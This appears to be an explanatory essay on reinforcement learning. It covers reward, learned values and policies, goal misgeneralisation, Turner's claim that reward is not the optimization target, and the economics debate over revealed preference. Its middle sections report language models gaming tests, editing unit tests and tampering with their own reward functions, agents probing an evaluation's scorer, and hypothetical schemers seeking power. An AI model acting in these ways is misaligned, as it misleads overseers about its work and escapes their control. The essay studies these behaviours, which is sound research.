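# Reward, learned valuations and policy when an AI system leaves its training distribution

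## Consequences, valuations and policies

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, a training process scores its behaviour with numbers called rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the agent to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. We can describe the trained agent by what its actions bring about, how it evaluates those results, or what it is disposed to do. If the agent has trained well, these descriptions usually agree with each other and with the reward, so people can use "it values the coin" and "it goes to the coin" interchangeably without harm. In situations unlike those of its training, however, the agent may competently pursue a result that was never rewarded, or act against value estimates it still holds. Psychologists tested for such differences in animals first, and the same issue now arises for reinforcement-learning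 agents and language models.

An *outcome* is a consequence of an action, described without mentioning the action or the agent's view of the consequence. For example, "the coin has left the floor" describes an outcome. A *learned valuation* is any evaluation of states, actions or outcomes that an agent acquired in training, whether or not it affects any of the agent's choices. The *policy* is the agent's set of dispositions, a mapping from its observations to the probabilities of its actions.

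*Reward*, by contrast, belongs to the training process. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, distinguishes a training phase, in which the agent's parameters change, from an execution phase, in which a frozen policy makes decisions. Some systems keep learning after deployment, such as a hotel pricing system Rawat mentions that went on updating its estimates in live operation. When the policy is frozen, the agent acts the same way whether or not anyone still computes a reward.

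### A corridor with a coin

A simple example is a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4 from left to right, with a wall at each end. The agent starts in cell 2 and can step left or right. If it steps into a wall, it stays where it is. In training, a coin always lies in cell 4, next to the right-hand wall. The only reward is 10 for taking the coin, which also ends the episode (one complete run).

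The standard formal model of such a task is the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a set of rewards, and a rule for which state and reward come next. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, write the rule as $p(s', r \mid s, a)$, the probability that the next state is $s'$ and the next reward is $r$, given the present state $s$ and action $a$. $S_t$, $A_t$ and $R_t$ stand for the state, action and reward at step $t$. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that matters for what comes next. The corridor's state therefore has two parts, the agent's cell and the coin's cell. Since the coin's cell never varies in training, an agent can ignore it and still do perfectly well during training.

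In the same notation a policy is $\pi(a \mid s) = \Pr\{A_t = a \mid S_t = s\}$, the probability of each action in each state. The policy "walk right" gives the action "right" a probability of 1 everywhere. What training tries to make large is the expected *return*, the sum of rewards with later ones discounted:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1; here it is 0.9. Walking right from cell 2 earns nothing on the first step and 10 on the second, so the return is $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Every other route gives a lower return. For example, a single step to the left along the way would reduce it to 7.29.

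A *value function* gives the return to expect from a state, for an agent that follows a particular policy from there on:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,].$$

Under the policy "walk right", cells 0, 1, 2 and 3 have values of 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10. Cell 4 has no entry because the episode ends there. Reward and value differ here. Standing in cell 3 earns nothing, but cell 3 has the highest value because the coin is one step away. An agent can learn these values from experience. It learns its estimates for cells 0 and 1 early in training, while it still wanders, and never visits those cells again once it has settled on walking right.

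### Where the agent keeps its values

Learned values and a policy can stand in quite different relations inside an agent. *Actor-critic* methods store them separately. As *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) describes the arrangement, the actor holds the policy and selects the actions, while the critic computes a value function for evaluating what the actor does. The evaluation takes the form of a temporal-difference error,

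$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

which is the gap between what a step turned out to be worth and the critic's earlier estimate. In the corridor, a step left from cell 2 gives $0 + 0.9 \times 8.1 - 9 = -1.71$, and training makes that step less likely in future. A step right gives $0 + 0.9 \times 10 - 9 = 0$, which leaves nothing to correct. The same error updates both the actor and the critic.

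*Q-learning* uses action values instead. An action value, written $Q(s,a)$, is the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. In cell 2, the action "right" has the value 9 and "left" has the value 7.29. The agent derives its policy from these values when it chooses an action, rather than storing the policy separately. One way to do this is the softmax rule, which makes the probability of each action proportional to the exponential of its value. In cell 2, this rule picks "right" about 85% of the time.

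A learned valuation may or may not play a part in choosing actions. Deleting the critic after training does not change an actor-critic agent's behavior, but deleting a Q-learning agent's action values leaves it without a policy.

### Reward and utility

Decision theory has its own way of attaching numbers to what an agent gets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act $A$ as

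$$EU(A) = \sum_{o \in O} P_A(o)\,U(o),$$

where $O$ is the set of outcomes, $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent performs $A$, and the utility function $U$ gives each outcome a real number. An agent maximises expected utility if it always picks an act for which this weighted average is highest. Most contemporary decision theorists take the numbers to measure preference. To say that one outcome has more utility than another, for some agent, is just to say that the agent prefers it.

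The sizes of the gaps between utilities matter, as well as their order. In the Encyclopedia's example, a walker decides whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If the utilities are 10 for staying dry without the umbrella, 5 for staying dry with it and 0 for getting wet, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If they are 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. Only positive linear changes, which multiply every utility by the same positive number and add the same constant to each, always leave the choice unchanged.

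Rawat warns economists that "the mapping is not exact" between reward and utility. A reward is a known function specified by someone outside the agent, whereas an analyst must infer a utility function from the agent's choices. Adding a constant also affects them differently. An agent's choices stay the same if 2 is added to the utility of every outcome, but adding 2 to every reward in the corridor changes the best policy. Each step then gives a reward of 2, and taking the coin gives 12. Fetching the coin returns $2 + 0.9 \times 12 = 12.8$, while moving about forever without touching it returns $2/(1-0.9) = 20$. The constant bonus favours longer episodes because rewards accumulate at each step.

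If we treat a whole episode as the outcome and its return as the utility, maximising expected return is a case of maximising expected utility. This utility function describes the task, but whether it also describes the trained agent depends on the choices the agent makes after training.

The reward also need not describe what the designer wanted. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls a reward function consequentialist if it depends only on the outcome and not on the actions. A reward for getting the coin is consequentialist in this sense, but a reward for each press of a "right" key would not be. The paper distinguishes a true reward function, which expresses the designer's preferences over outcomes and is unknown to the agent, from the proxy that the agent optimises instead. One common proxy is a neural network fitted to people's choices between samples of behaviour.

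Fitting a reward function to people's choices can itself confuse reward with value. The common method assumes that people compare the total reward within each sample. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers people who also count how promising a position each sample ends in. It proves that, when the comparisons are between different steps from the same state, the fitted reward function can differ from the value function by only a constant. In the corridor, a sensible person prefers a step into cell 3 to a step into cell 1 because it leads towards the coin, though neither step earns any reward. The fitted function would then give cell 3 a reward of its own.

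De Font Reaulx observes that reward in a standard Markov decision process both teaches the agent and defines what it should aim at, and proposes separating the two. In this proposal, a hidden quantity defines the aim, and reward signals are observations that provide evidence about it. The reward of 10 would then be evidence about what is worth having in the corridor, and an agent could in principle revise its view in light of other evidence.

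### Moving the coin

*Distribution shift* is a change between the situations an agent trained on and those it now meets. Wibowo and colleagues define it through the joint distribution of everything that happens in one step of interaction, namely the state $s$, the observation $o$, the action $a$, the next state $s'$ and the reward $r$:

$$p_{\text{pre}}(s, o, a, s', r) \neq p_{\text{post}}(s, o, a, s', r).$$

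They trace every such mismatch to a change in at least one of five components: the starting state, how states produce observations, how hardware or software implements the policy, how the environment moves from state to state, and how rewards are generated. They do not count it as a shift if the data look different only because the agent has updated its parameters through learning.

If the coin is now placed in cell 0, only the starting state changes, because the coin's position is part of the state. The reward rule still gives 10 for taking the coin. If the actor and the critic both learned to rely on the agent's own position, as training allowed, the policy "walk right" takes the agent to cell 4, where it pushes against the wall and collects nothing. Walking two steps left from the start would have given a return of 9.

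| Coin now in cell 0 | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values the critic learned in training | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 | none |
| True values of "walk right" | episode over | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True values of the best policy | episode over | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 7.29 |

The learned values still rise to the right, while the best attainable values now rise to the left. The agent will get 0, although the critic's estimate at the starting cell equals the best available return, 9. These two values match only because the corridor is symmetric.

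This failure leaves open what went wrong inside the agent. An actor that had stored "right" as a habit would end up in cell 4, and so would an agent that consulted its learned values before each step and moved towards the higher one. Another change to the corridor can tell them apart. The coin stays in cell 0, but the right-hand wall becomes permeable and cells 5, 6 and 7 are added beyond it, which changes the rule by which the environment moves from state to state. The critic was never trained to estimate a value for cell 4, where the episode ended, or for the new cells, which did not exist, so its output there depends on how it generalises. If it gives 10 in cell 4 and 2 in each cell beyond, an agent that steps towards the higher value will reach cell 4 and then shuttle between cells 3 and 4. An actor with a stored disposition to go right will walk through the wall to cell 7, although the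 learned values peak just before it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports this split between policy and learned values in an agent trained on the video game CoinRun.

The test requires both changes to the corridor. If the coin were still in cell 4, a permeable wall would make no difference, because the episode would end before the agent could reach the opening. Wibowo and colleagues likewise specify in their definition that a changed component alters the joint distribution only if the change affects situations that actually occur.

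### Three goals that training cannot separate

An observer who watched only the training episodes might say that the agent goes to the coin, goes to the wall, or goes right. Each description can be turned into a rule that gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode when the agent enters a particular cell: the coin's cell, the cell against the right-hand wall, or the rightmost cell within reach. In the training corridor, all three are cell 4. The rules therefore give the same reward on every possible training episode, including those in which the agent wanders left and never arrives, so more episodes of the same kind would not distinguish them.

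| Goal | Training corridor | Coin in cell 0, solid wall | Coin in cell 0, permeable wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | right, to cell 4 | left, to cell 0 | left, to cell 0 |
| Go to the wall | right, to cell 4 | right, to cell 4 | right, to cell 4 and no further |
| Go right | right, to cell 4 | right, to cell 4 | right, to cell 7 |

Langosco and colleagues call the objective the designers meant the agent to pursue, here the coin, the *intended objective*. They call the objective the agent appears to optimise under the new conditions its *behavioural objective*. "Go to the wall" and "go right" are *proxy goals*, which coincide with the intended objective in training but can diverge from it elsewhere. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent competently pursues such a proxy after a shift and earns little reward as a result. An agent that moved aimlessly around the changed corridor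 would also earn little reward, but that would be a failure of capability.

The agent that walks through the wall raises two questions. The first, a causal one, is whether the stored policy, the learned values or the agent's information about what its actions lead to drives behaviour after a shift. All three favoured moving right in training, so good performance there doesn't show which of them drove behaviour. Finding out requires an intervention that makes them favour different actions, as the permeable wall does.

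It is also unclear whether one utility function can summarise the agent at all. The reward used to train it favours the coin, its critic's estimates favour the wall, and its actions fit "go right". If only the actions count, a utility function that ranks cells by how far right they lie accounts for everything the agent has done so far, but this does not establish how the agent works internally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* point out that a utility function derived from an agent's preferences need not represent its actual desires, and that another formula might match its psychology better. The same note adds that inference to the best explanation still seems to favour using the derived function as a guide to the agent's beliefs and desires. That inference is weak for the agent in the corridor, because a fixed habit of stepping right explains its behaviour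 just as well.

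## What reward does in training, and whether agents come to seek it

An agent can acquire a habit of stepping right without ever representing a coin, a wall or a reward. *Policy-gradient* algorithms, which adjust a policy's parameters directly, can build such habits. The earliest, according to *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is REINFORCE. It runs whole episodes, adds up the rewards that followed each action, and shifts the parameters so that actions with high returns become more likely. Its parts are simple enough to work through by hand, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that they are still relevant to modern algorithms.

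### One update on a two-armed bandit

A two-armed bandit is a slot machine with two levers. Here the left arm always pays 1 and the right arm always pays 0. The policy has a single adjustable parameter, a *logit* $z$, which fixes the probability of pulling left:

$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

At $z = 0$ the two arms are equally likely. After each pull, REINFORCE changes the logit by

$$\Delta z = \alpha\,(G - b)\,\frac{\partial \log \pi(a)}{\partial z}.$$

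The step size $\alpha$ is a positive number that controls how far one experience can move the policy. $G$ is the return, which in this one-step task is the payout. The baseline $b$ is a reference level that the algorithm subtracts from the return. The last factor measures how the log-probability of the chosen action responds to a small change in the logit. The algorithm's name abbreviates these parts (reward increment, nonnegative factor, offset reinforcement, characteristic eligibility). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* suggests that the phrase was made up to fit the acronym.

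Suppose the step size is 1, the baseline is 0, and the agent happens to pull left. For a left pull, the last factor is $1 - P(\text{left})$, which starts at 0.5. The update is $1 \times 1 \times 0.5$, so the logit moves from 0 to 0.5 and the probability of left rises from 0.50 to 0.62. Two more left pulls raise it to 0.71 and then 0.76. The increments shrink because the last factor gets smaller as left becomes more likely. A right pull gives a reward of 0, which makes the update zero and leaves the policy unchanged.

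A baseline changes the individual steps but not their average. With $b = 0.5$, a left pull from the starting point raises the logit by 0.25. A right pull also raises it by 0.25, because its payout is below the baseline and the update makes right less likely. Without the baseline, a left pull adds 0.5 and a right pull adds nothing, so the average is still 0.25. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the general result that baselines leave the expected gradient unchanged and often reduce the variance of gradient estimates.

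*An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines the training loss as the negative log-probability of an action times the sum of the rewards that followed, so reward acts as a multiplier. In a bandit with no baseline, a payout of 2 at step size 1 has exactly the same effect on the policy as a payout of 1 at step size 2. The policy never receives the reward as input, and in this bandit it has no input at all.

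Suppose training continues until the policy pulls left 95% of the time. We then freeze the logit and swap the rewards, so that right gives 1 and left gives 0. The policy still pulls left 95% of the time, because reward can change it only through the update, which has stopped. Its average reward falls from 0.95 to 0.05 per pull. Restarting training helps, but slowly at first. With no baseline, left pulls now produce no update, and the policy takes about twenty pulls on average to first pull right. That pull lowers the probability of left to 0.88.

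In longer episodes, REINFORCE spreads credit crudely over many actions. In the corridor with the coin, an agent might start in cell 2, step left by mistake, and then walk right to the coin in cell 4. The four steps have returns of 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10. With no baseline, REINFORCE strengthens all four, including the mistake, because a reward came later. The mistake becomes less likely only because stepping right from cell 2 gets a larger boost in other episodes. With a baseline of 9, the value of cell 2 under the best policy, the first step gets a credit of $-1.71$, the same as the critic's error for that step, and the update weakens it at once.

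### Turner's argument

In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI alignment researcher Alex Turner generalises from this kind of learning to argue that what training does to an agent is distinct from what the agent then tries to do. Turner says many researchers confuse the two when they expect a sufficiently capable trained agent to pursue reward itself, and that textbooks encourage this expectation by describing reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a reward signal.

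Turner starts from the mechanical fact that reward changes the agent. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever in the network led to the success, such as a rule that grabs an object when the robot's trash detector fires near the centre of its view. Turner proposes replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" suggests something pleasant that the agent must want.

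The next premise is that the policy need not represent reward. As the robot works, it processes information about trash, cans and floors, and a button press can strengthen these computations without creating any about the button. Some people expect the robot to have thoughts about reward early on, which training then strengthens. Turner replies that if the robot always worked in a blue room, nobody would expect it to start putting trash away for the sake of blue walls, even though blue walls were present at every success.

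Turner concludes that we should not expect agents to value reward by default. The robot may eventually learn that the button triggers updates and that it could press the button itself. But the computations that training has already strengthened determine whether it does, and these concern trash. A robot that cared about clean floors could also foresee that pressing the button would reinforce button-pressing, and that it would then put less trash in the can. This would give it a reason to leave the button alone, much as people avoid a drug because they foresee what it would make them want.

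The essay defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward without a completed task over a completed task without reward. Under this definition, a reward optimizer need not explicitly represent reward, and an agent can earn a lot of reward without being one, as the robot that fills its can all day does.

Turner also denies that reward is a kind of utility function, because reward sets a schedule of reinforcement and does not rank outcomes. The essay's main example is reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for intermediate steps. A designer might add a small reward for each step towards the coin in the corridor to speed up learning, without caring about the steps themselves.

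Some algorithms provably converge to a policy that maximises reward, which seems to suggest that agents do come to seek it. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of estimates for every state and repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it, so a large reward in a remote state eventually changes behaviour everywhere. Turner replies that these guarantees need conditions that no agent in the real world meets. One is that the agent tries every action at least once, which would soon destroy it. REINFORCE learns only from episodes that took place, so a coin worth 1,000 behind a door that the agent never opens has no effect on its policy.

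In a note added in September 2023, Turner narrowed the essay's claim to *model-free* policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and the later PPO. Model-free methods improve a policy from the returns it receives, without using a model to predict what other actions would bring. Turner expected similar conclusions for many model-based systems, but not for AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to choose actions by their expected reward. Turner guessed that the important factor was how much of an agent's computation at run time is search.

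### Objections to the premises

The claim that reward strengthens the computations behind a rewarded action goes slightly further than the mathematics supports. A gradient step makes the action more probable through whichever parameter changes do so most readily. These changes often act on the computation that produced the action, but they could instead create a different computation with the same output. In line with this, Turner revised his essay in November 2022, replacing the statement that reward reinforces preceding computations with the statement that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

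The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a more damaging objection to the idea that trained agents need not seek reward. Once a system understands the world well, Christiano argued, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to get more reward than a policy of trying to complete the task. Gradient descent favours policies that get more reward, so it should tend to find the reward-directed one. Turner's defence relied on limited exploration: an agent that never experiences the reward from seizing the reward button is not trained to seize it. Christiano answered that ordinary training is enough, because reward and task completion already differ there unless the designers' reward signal is perfect.

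Suppose a language model trains on 100 coding tasks, two of which have faulty tests that reject correct code. A model that always writes correct code passes 98 tasks. One that writes whatever it expects to pass can pass all 100, so training favours it over the honest model. But a model that writes correct code and has a habit of special-casing its answer when a test looks wrong also passes all 100. Christiano's argument is a strong reason to doubt that training will produce a model simply devoted to the task, but it doesn't settle whether training will instead produce a reward-seeker or a model with a collection of habits that earn reward.

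The restriction to model-free algorithms also protects less than it seems to, because such an algorithm can train a policy that responds to reward after training has ended. Suppose each episode of the bandit lasts ten pulls, a coin toss decides which arm pays throughout, and the policy observes its last choice and payout. Always pulling left earns 5 on average. A policy that stays with an arm after a payout and switches after a zero earns 9.5, so REINFORCE will favour it. If we freeze this policy and swap the payoffs halfway through an episode, it switches arms after one pull without a payout. The difference from the earlier bandit comes from what the policy observes, not from the algorithm. If someone tampered with the display that reports the payout, the policy would respond to the displayed payout rather than the real one.

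Other systems use reward, or a learned estimate of it, directly when they choose. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a language model writes $n$ answers, a separate model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one, with no further training. Game-playing programs that search through future moves also compare predicted results before acting. Turner's argument does not rule out reward-directed choice in designs like these, and he accepts that a system can choose this way when he makes an exception for AIXI.

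Developers also select for reward when they compare training runs, tune their algorithms and discard policies that score badly. Turner argues that selection arguments in general prove too much. Evolution selected our ancestors for the number of their descendants, yet people do not generally organise their lives around maximising that number. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever reliably goes with it. If the only rewarded goal in a training environment is also the only red object there, the process selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

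The comparison with evolution does show that selection for a quantity need not produce an agent that pursues it. How likely an agent is to pursue reward depends on what else correlates with reward in training. Turner concedes in the essay that when training covers many unrelated tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, thoughts about reward could help in all of them, whereas each task strengthens its own specialised habits only in its own context. A red object can correlate with reward in one environment, but hundreds of different tasks share few features other than reward itself or the expectation of a good score.

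Language models weaken another part of the original case, Turner's 2022 assumption that an agent would know nothing about reward early in training, when its main motives were forming. A language model has already read about reinforcement learning before it is trained that way. In a later essay, Turner withdrew the argument based on that assumption and accepted that a model could already have thoughts about reward, which training could strengthen. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, partly for this reason and partly because he thinks that a model might imitate stories in which clever AI systems chase reward, and that developers could probably get a language model to prioritise reward just by telling it to.

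He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer, and he has described the published result that would count against this prediction. A system given standard training, without instructions or demonstrations that promote the behaviour, would have to choose a higher reward signal over a completed task more than 70% of the time, across diverse tasks. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by altering the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

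### What reward hacking shows

Language models often earn reward in ways their developers did not intend. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, defines *reward hacking* as exploiting unintended shortcuts in a reward function to score highly without doing the task as designed. For example, a coding model may alter the unit tests, the small programs that check its work, instead of fixing its code. The survey attributes the problem to the difficulty of writing a reward function that captures the true objective, and cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

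REINFORCE does not prevent reward hacking, because a hard-coded answer and a correct program get the same multiplier if both pass the tests. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied the problem by adapting the AI Safety Gridworlds, small environments first built for deep reinforcement learning, for use with language models. Reinforcement learning did not correct the agents' failures. The paper attributes them to capable models optimising a proxy, and suggests that standard improvements to exploration and credit assignment may not be enough. We should expect this from the update rule, because better exploration helps an agent find high proxy reward and better credit assignment identifies more precisely which actions produced it, but neither adds information about what the designer wanted.

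A model that hacks its reward may not be seeking reward. In a later essay, Turner argues that the term "reward hacking" has covered two different behaviours since 2016. In *specification gaming*, an AI finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well, such as hard-coding the results that a test expects. In *reward optimisation*, it tries to raise the numerical reward for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the reward function so that it always returns the largest possible number. Turner says that nearly everything observed so far is specification gaming. A model could game tests because training strengthened that habit, without valuing a high score for its own sake.

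Turner's main evidence on tampering comes from Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which researchers tried to lead Claude in stages towards modifying its own reward function. By Turner's count, it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is reasonable evidence that the model was hard to lead into tampering. It is much weaker evidence about other kinds of reward optimisation, because an agent can also choose ordinary actions for the sake of their reward. Turner acknowledges that nobody knows how to test reliably for this.

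A model's written reasoning does not settle whether it seeks reward either. Turner notes that a model that writes that it should do something "to get higher reward" may be using a loose expression for doing well, or repeating the way AI systems talk in its training text. It may also want reward as a means to some other goal, or for its own sake. The same difficulty arises outside training. In July 2026, roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys.

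### Hacking learned from honest answers

If training strengthens more than the final action, a model might learn to hack even when every answer it trains on is honest. Azarbal and colleagues tested this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025). They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini coding problems along with their test cases. One test case in each problem was wrong, so a program could pass every test only by treating that case specially. In the system prompt, they told the model to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, and warned that it would otherwise get no reward. With this prompt, the model hacked 28% of the time, as judged by another language model.

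The researchers then built a training set with no hacks. They sampled ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones, and filtered out any remaining hacks. Azarbal also read many of the 146 final samples and removed two or three special-cased solutions that the judge had missed.

They fine-tuned the model on these honest answers in two ways. In standard training, each answer kept the prompt that had encouraged hacking. In *re-contextualised* training, they removed the encouragement, so the model learned to give the same answers to a neutral request. They then measured hacking on new problems from the same set. Standard training reduced hacking, as one would expect. Re-contextualised training raised it significantly above the original model's rate.

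The likely explanation is that the samples included the model's reasoning as well as its final programs, and fine-tuning makes every word of a sample more likely. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% identified a test as incorrect. In one passage, the model considered writing a conditional structure to get around the wrong expectations, then decided to implement the correct logic first. The labels on the final programs were all correct, but training also taught the model to think about passing tests when nobody had asked it to.

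The team also considered whether the effect came from *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from text written by a closely related model, even if the text seems unrelated to that trait. To check, they trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates, but in every model re-contextualised training left more hacking than standard training did. Subliminal learning may have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was largest, but it cannot be the whole explanation.

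The experiment used only one coding task and a multiple-choice variant of it. The team did not train on the answers without the reasoning, which would be the most direct test of their explanation. Re-contextualised training on honest answers produced nearly as much hacking as standard training on only hacks. This comparison needs care because the standard version kept the prompt that asked for hacking. A model trained that way can learn to hack on request, which should carry over less to a neutral prompt. Azarbal and colleagues say the mechanism they propose is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

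Turner, who mentored the project, called the result a win for the view that reward reinforces earlier computations. The result supports the idea that the reasoning behind an action affects what a model learns from it. But the model wrote this reasoning down, and it was part of the training text. Training on written thoughts about hacking could encourage hacking even if reward does not strengthen the hidden computations behind an action in the same way. Other readers of the study pointed out that researchers had warned for years about policies that earn high reward for the wrong reasons.

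Azarbal has since helped to develop a reversed version of the method, which generates answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour, attaches them to prompts that are more tolerant of it, and then reinforces the model on the result. The aim is to carry good behaviour over into a context that would allow bad behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues (November 2025) found a related effect in Anthropic's production training environments, where changing how the prompt framed reward hacking changed what the model generalised from it. A model can evidently learn different things from the same rewarded act depending on the context.

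### Motives that fit the same training

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the *behavioural selection model*, a way to compare motives that would lead to the same rewarded behaviour. Its unit is the *cognitive pattern*, a piece of the AI's processing that influences its actions. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains the method with a causal graph. The graph traces the consequences of a pattern's actions in training, from results such as passing a test and receiving reward to whether the pattern still influences the AI after deployment. Patterns whose actions contribute most to their own survival are more likely to be present in the deployed system.

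Three kinds of pattern do well by this standard. A *fitness-seeker* aims at its own influence in deployment, or at a close cause of that influence, such as reward. A *schemer* seeks that influence as a means to power and to some further long-term goal. A *kludge* is a collection of narrower motives, such as hard-coding test cases and flattering users, that together happen to score well in training. Each would hack a faulty test if doing so were rewarded, so we cannot tell from the hacking alone which kind produced it.

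The difference between them would show if we made the coding model an offer that tests Turner's definition directly. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) calls such an experiment an "honest test". Developers truthfully offer the AI control over its own training process inside an isolated container and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum.

| Motive | Coding task with a faulty test | Offer to set its own reward |
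|---|---|---|
| Seeks reward on the current episode | special-cases the answer | takes the offer, if it believes it |
| Seeks influence in deployment | special-cases the answer | declines if accepting would get it withdrawn |
| Schemes for long-term power | special-cases the answer | declines if accepting would cost it later power |
| Kludge of trained habits | special-cases the answer | depends on which habits the offer triggers |

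Taking the offer would be strong evidence of a misaligned motive, though perhaps not of reward-seeking in particular. Refusing it proves little, because a reward-seeker may suspect that the developers will interrupt it and train against what it did. Training against such behaviour may only teach the model to distrust honest offers, or may favour motives that are harder to notice.

In the model, reward-seeking is one of a family of motives, some of which differ from it in small but testable ways. REINFORCE strengthens an action according to its return. Suppose an agent can receive a reward of either 10 now or 11 one step later, with a discount factor of 0.9. The returns are 10 and 9.9, so training favours taking the 10, although an agent that cared about the undiscounted total for the episode would wait for the 11. *Fitness-Seekers* argues that where these two motives lead to different actions,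 training should favour seeking the return on each action over seeking the episode's total reward. Language models usually receive a single reward at the end of an episode, and both motives then lead to the same behaviour, so training cannot favour one over the other.

When several motives earn equal reward, something other than reward must decide which one develops. *Fitness-Seekers* calls these other influences "implicit priors". A single goal that applies everywhere may have an advantage because every task reinforces it, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges. Scheming also requires the reasoning that earning reward now serves a later goal. If training never draws on that reasoning separately, it may disappear and leave a fitness-seeker. These considerations are plausible, but nobody has measured how strong they are, so the model provides a list of candidate motives without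 probabilities.

The model allows a larger role for reward-seeking than Turner's argument does. *Fitness-Seekers* reports signs of motives resembling reward-seeking in some current models, while Turner reads the available evidence as specification gaming. On both views, high reward in training does not identify the motive behind it, and it matters which motive an AI has. A competent reward-seeker would look for new ways to raise its reward whenever its situation offered them, while a system that had only learned to special-case faulty tests would be unlikely to extend that habit to an elaborate and unfamiliar plan.

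The follow-up post adds that selection may not be the main influence on an AI's motives. The original model left out an AI's reflection on its own aims, which the post says could be the dominant cause. It compares this with humans, many of whose motives come from culture rather than from selection in the ancestral environment. The post also predicts that AI motives will keep changing during deployment as systems gain longer memories and more contact with one another.

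## When an agent's valuations cause its choices

Calling a model a reward-seeker makes a claim about what it values, which can be read in two ways. "The agent values the coin" may summarise a pattern in the agent's choices, or it may describe an internal state that produces them. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, use *behaviourism* for the view that preferences only redescribe behaviour and *mentalism* for the view that they are real states of the agent. The difference matters most after a distribution shift, because an accurate summary of past choices can be a poor guide to new ones.

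### Preference as a pattern and as a state

In one of Dietrich and List's examples, Franz leaves his office to buy a cappuccino. An economist explains this by Franz's preference for coffee and his belief that the café has some and the office does not, and can formalise the explanation with a utility function and a set of probabilities. Behaviourists treat these as a compact record of what Franz does, while mentalists think the preference corresponds to something in Franz and that his behaviour is indirect evidence for it, as a trail in a cloud chamber is evidence for an electron.

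In economics, behaviourism is most influential in revealed preference theory, which began in 1938, when Paul Samuelson tried to derive the theory of demand from observable choices alone. Gul and Pesendorfer defended a radical version in 2008, in which only choices count as evidence and two theories that predict the same choices are the same theory. Dietrich and List point out that these claims are separable, since an economist can use only choices as evidence and still hold that they are evidence of something other than choices.

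One of the better arguments for behaviourism is that a consistent preference ranking has to be more detailed than people's actual attitudes seem to be. The argument comes from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, and Beck (2024) presents it in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* in order to reply to it. Suppose a woman drinks coffee on Monday because she likes the taste, and tea on Tuesday because she wants steady nerves for an important meeting. No single ranking of coffee and tea fits both days. A consistent ranking needs options such as "coffee on a quiet day" and "tea before a meeting", and there is little evidence that people form such elaborate attitudes before they choose. On Monday she simply wanted coffee, so the consistent ranking looks more like an economist's summary than a state of her mind. Behaviourism also lets the same theory cover agents that decide by very different processes.

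Beck replies that mentalism can be this general too. On a functionalist view, a state counts as a preference because of its role in producing action, whatever it is made of and whether or not the agent is conscious of it. The whole mechanism that leads the woman to choose coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings could be her preference.

Dietrich and List's main argument for mentalism appeals to ordinary scientific practice. Scientists provisionally accept that the things their best theories refer to exist, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories. The best theories of economic choice refer to preferences and beliefs, so economists should accept that these exist. The argument applies to a trained network only if the best theory of that network includes a valuation. The best theory of an agent that always steps right may not need one.

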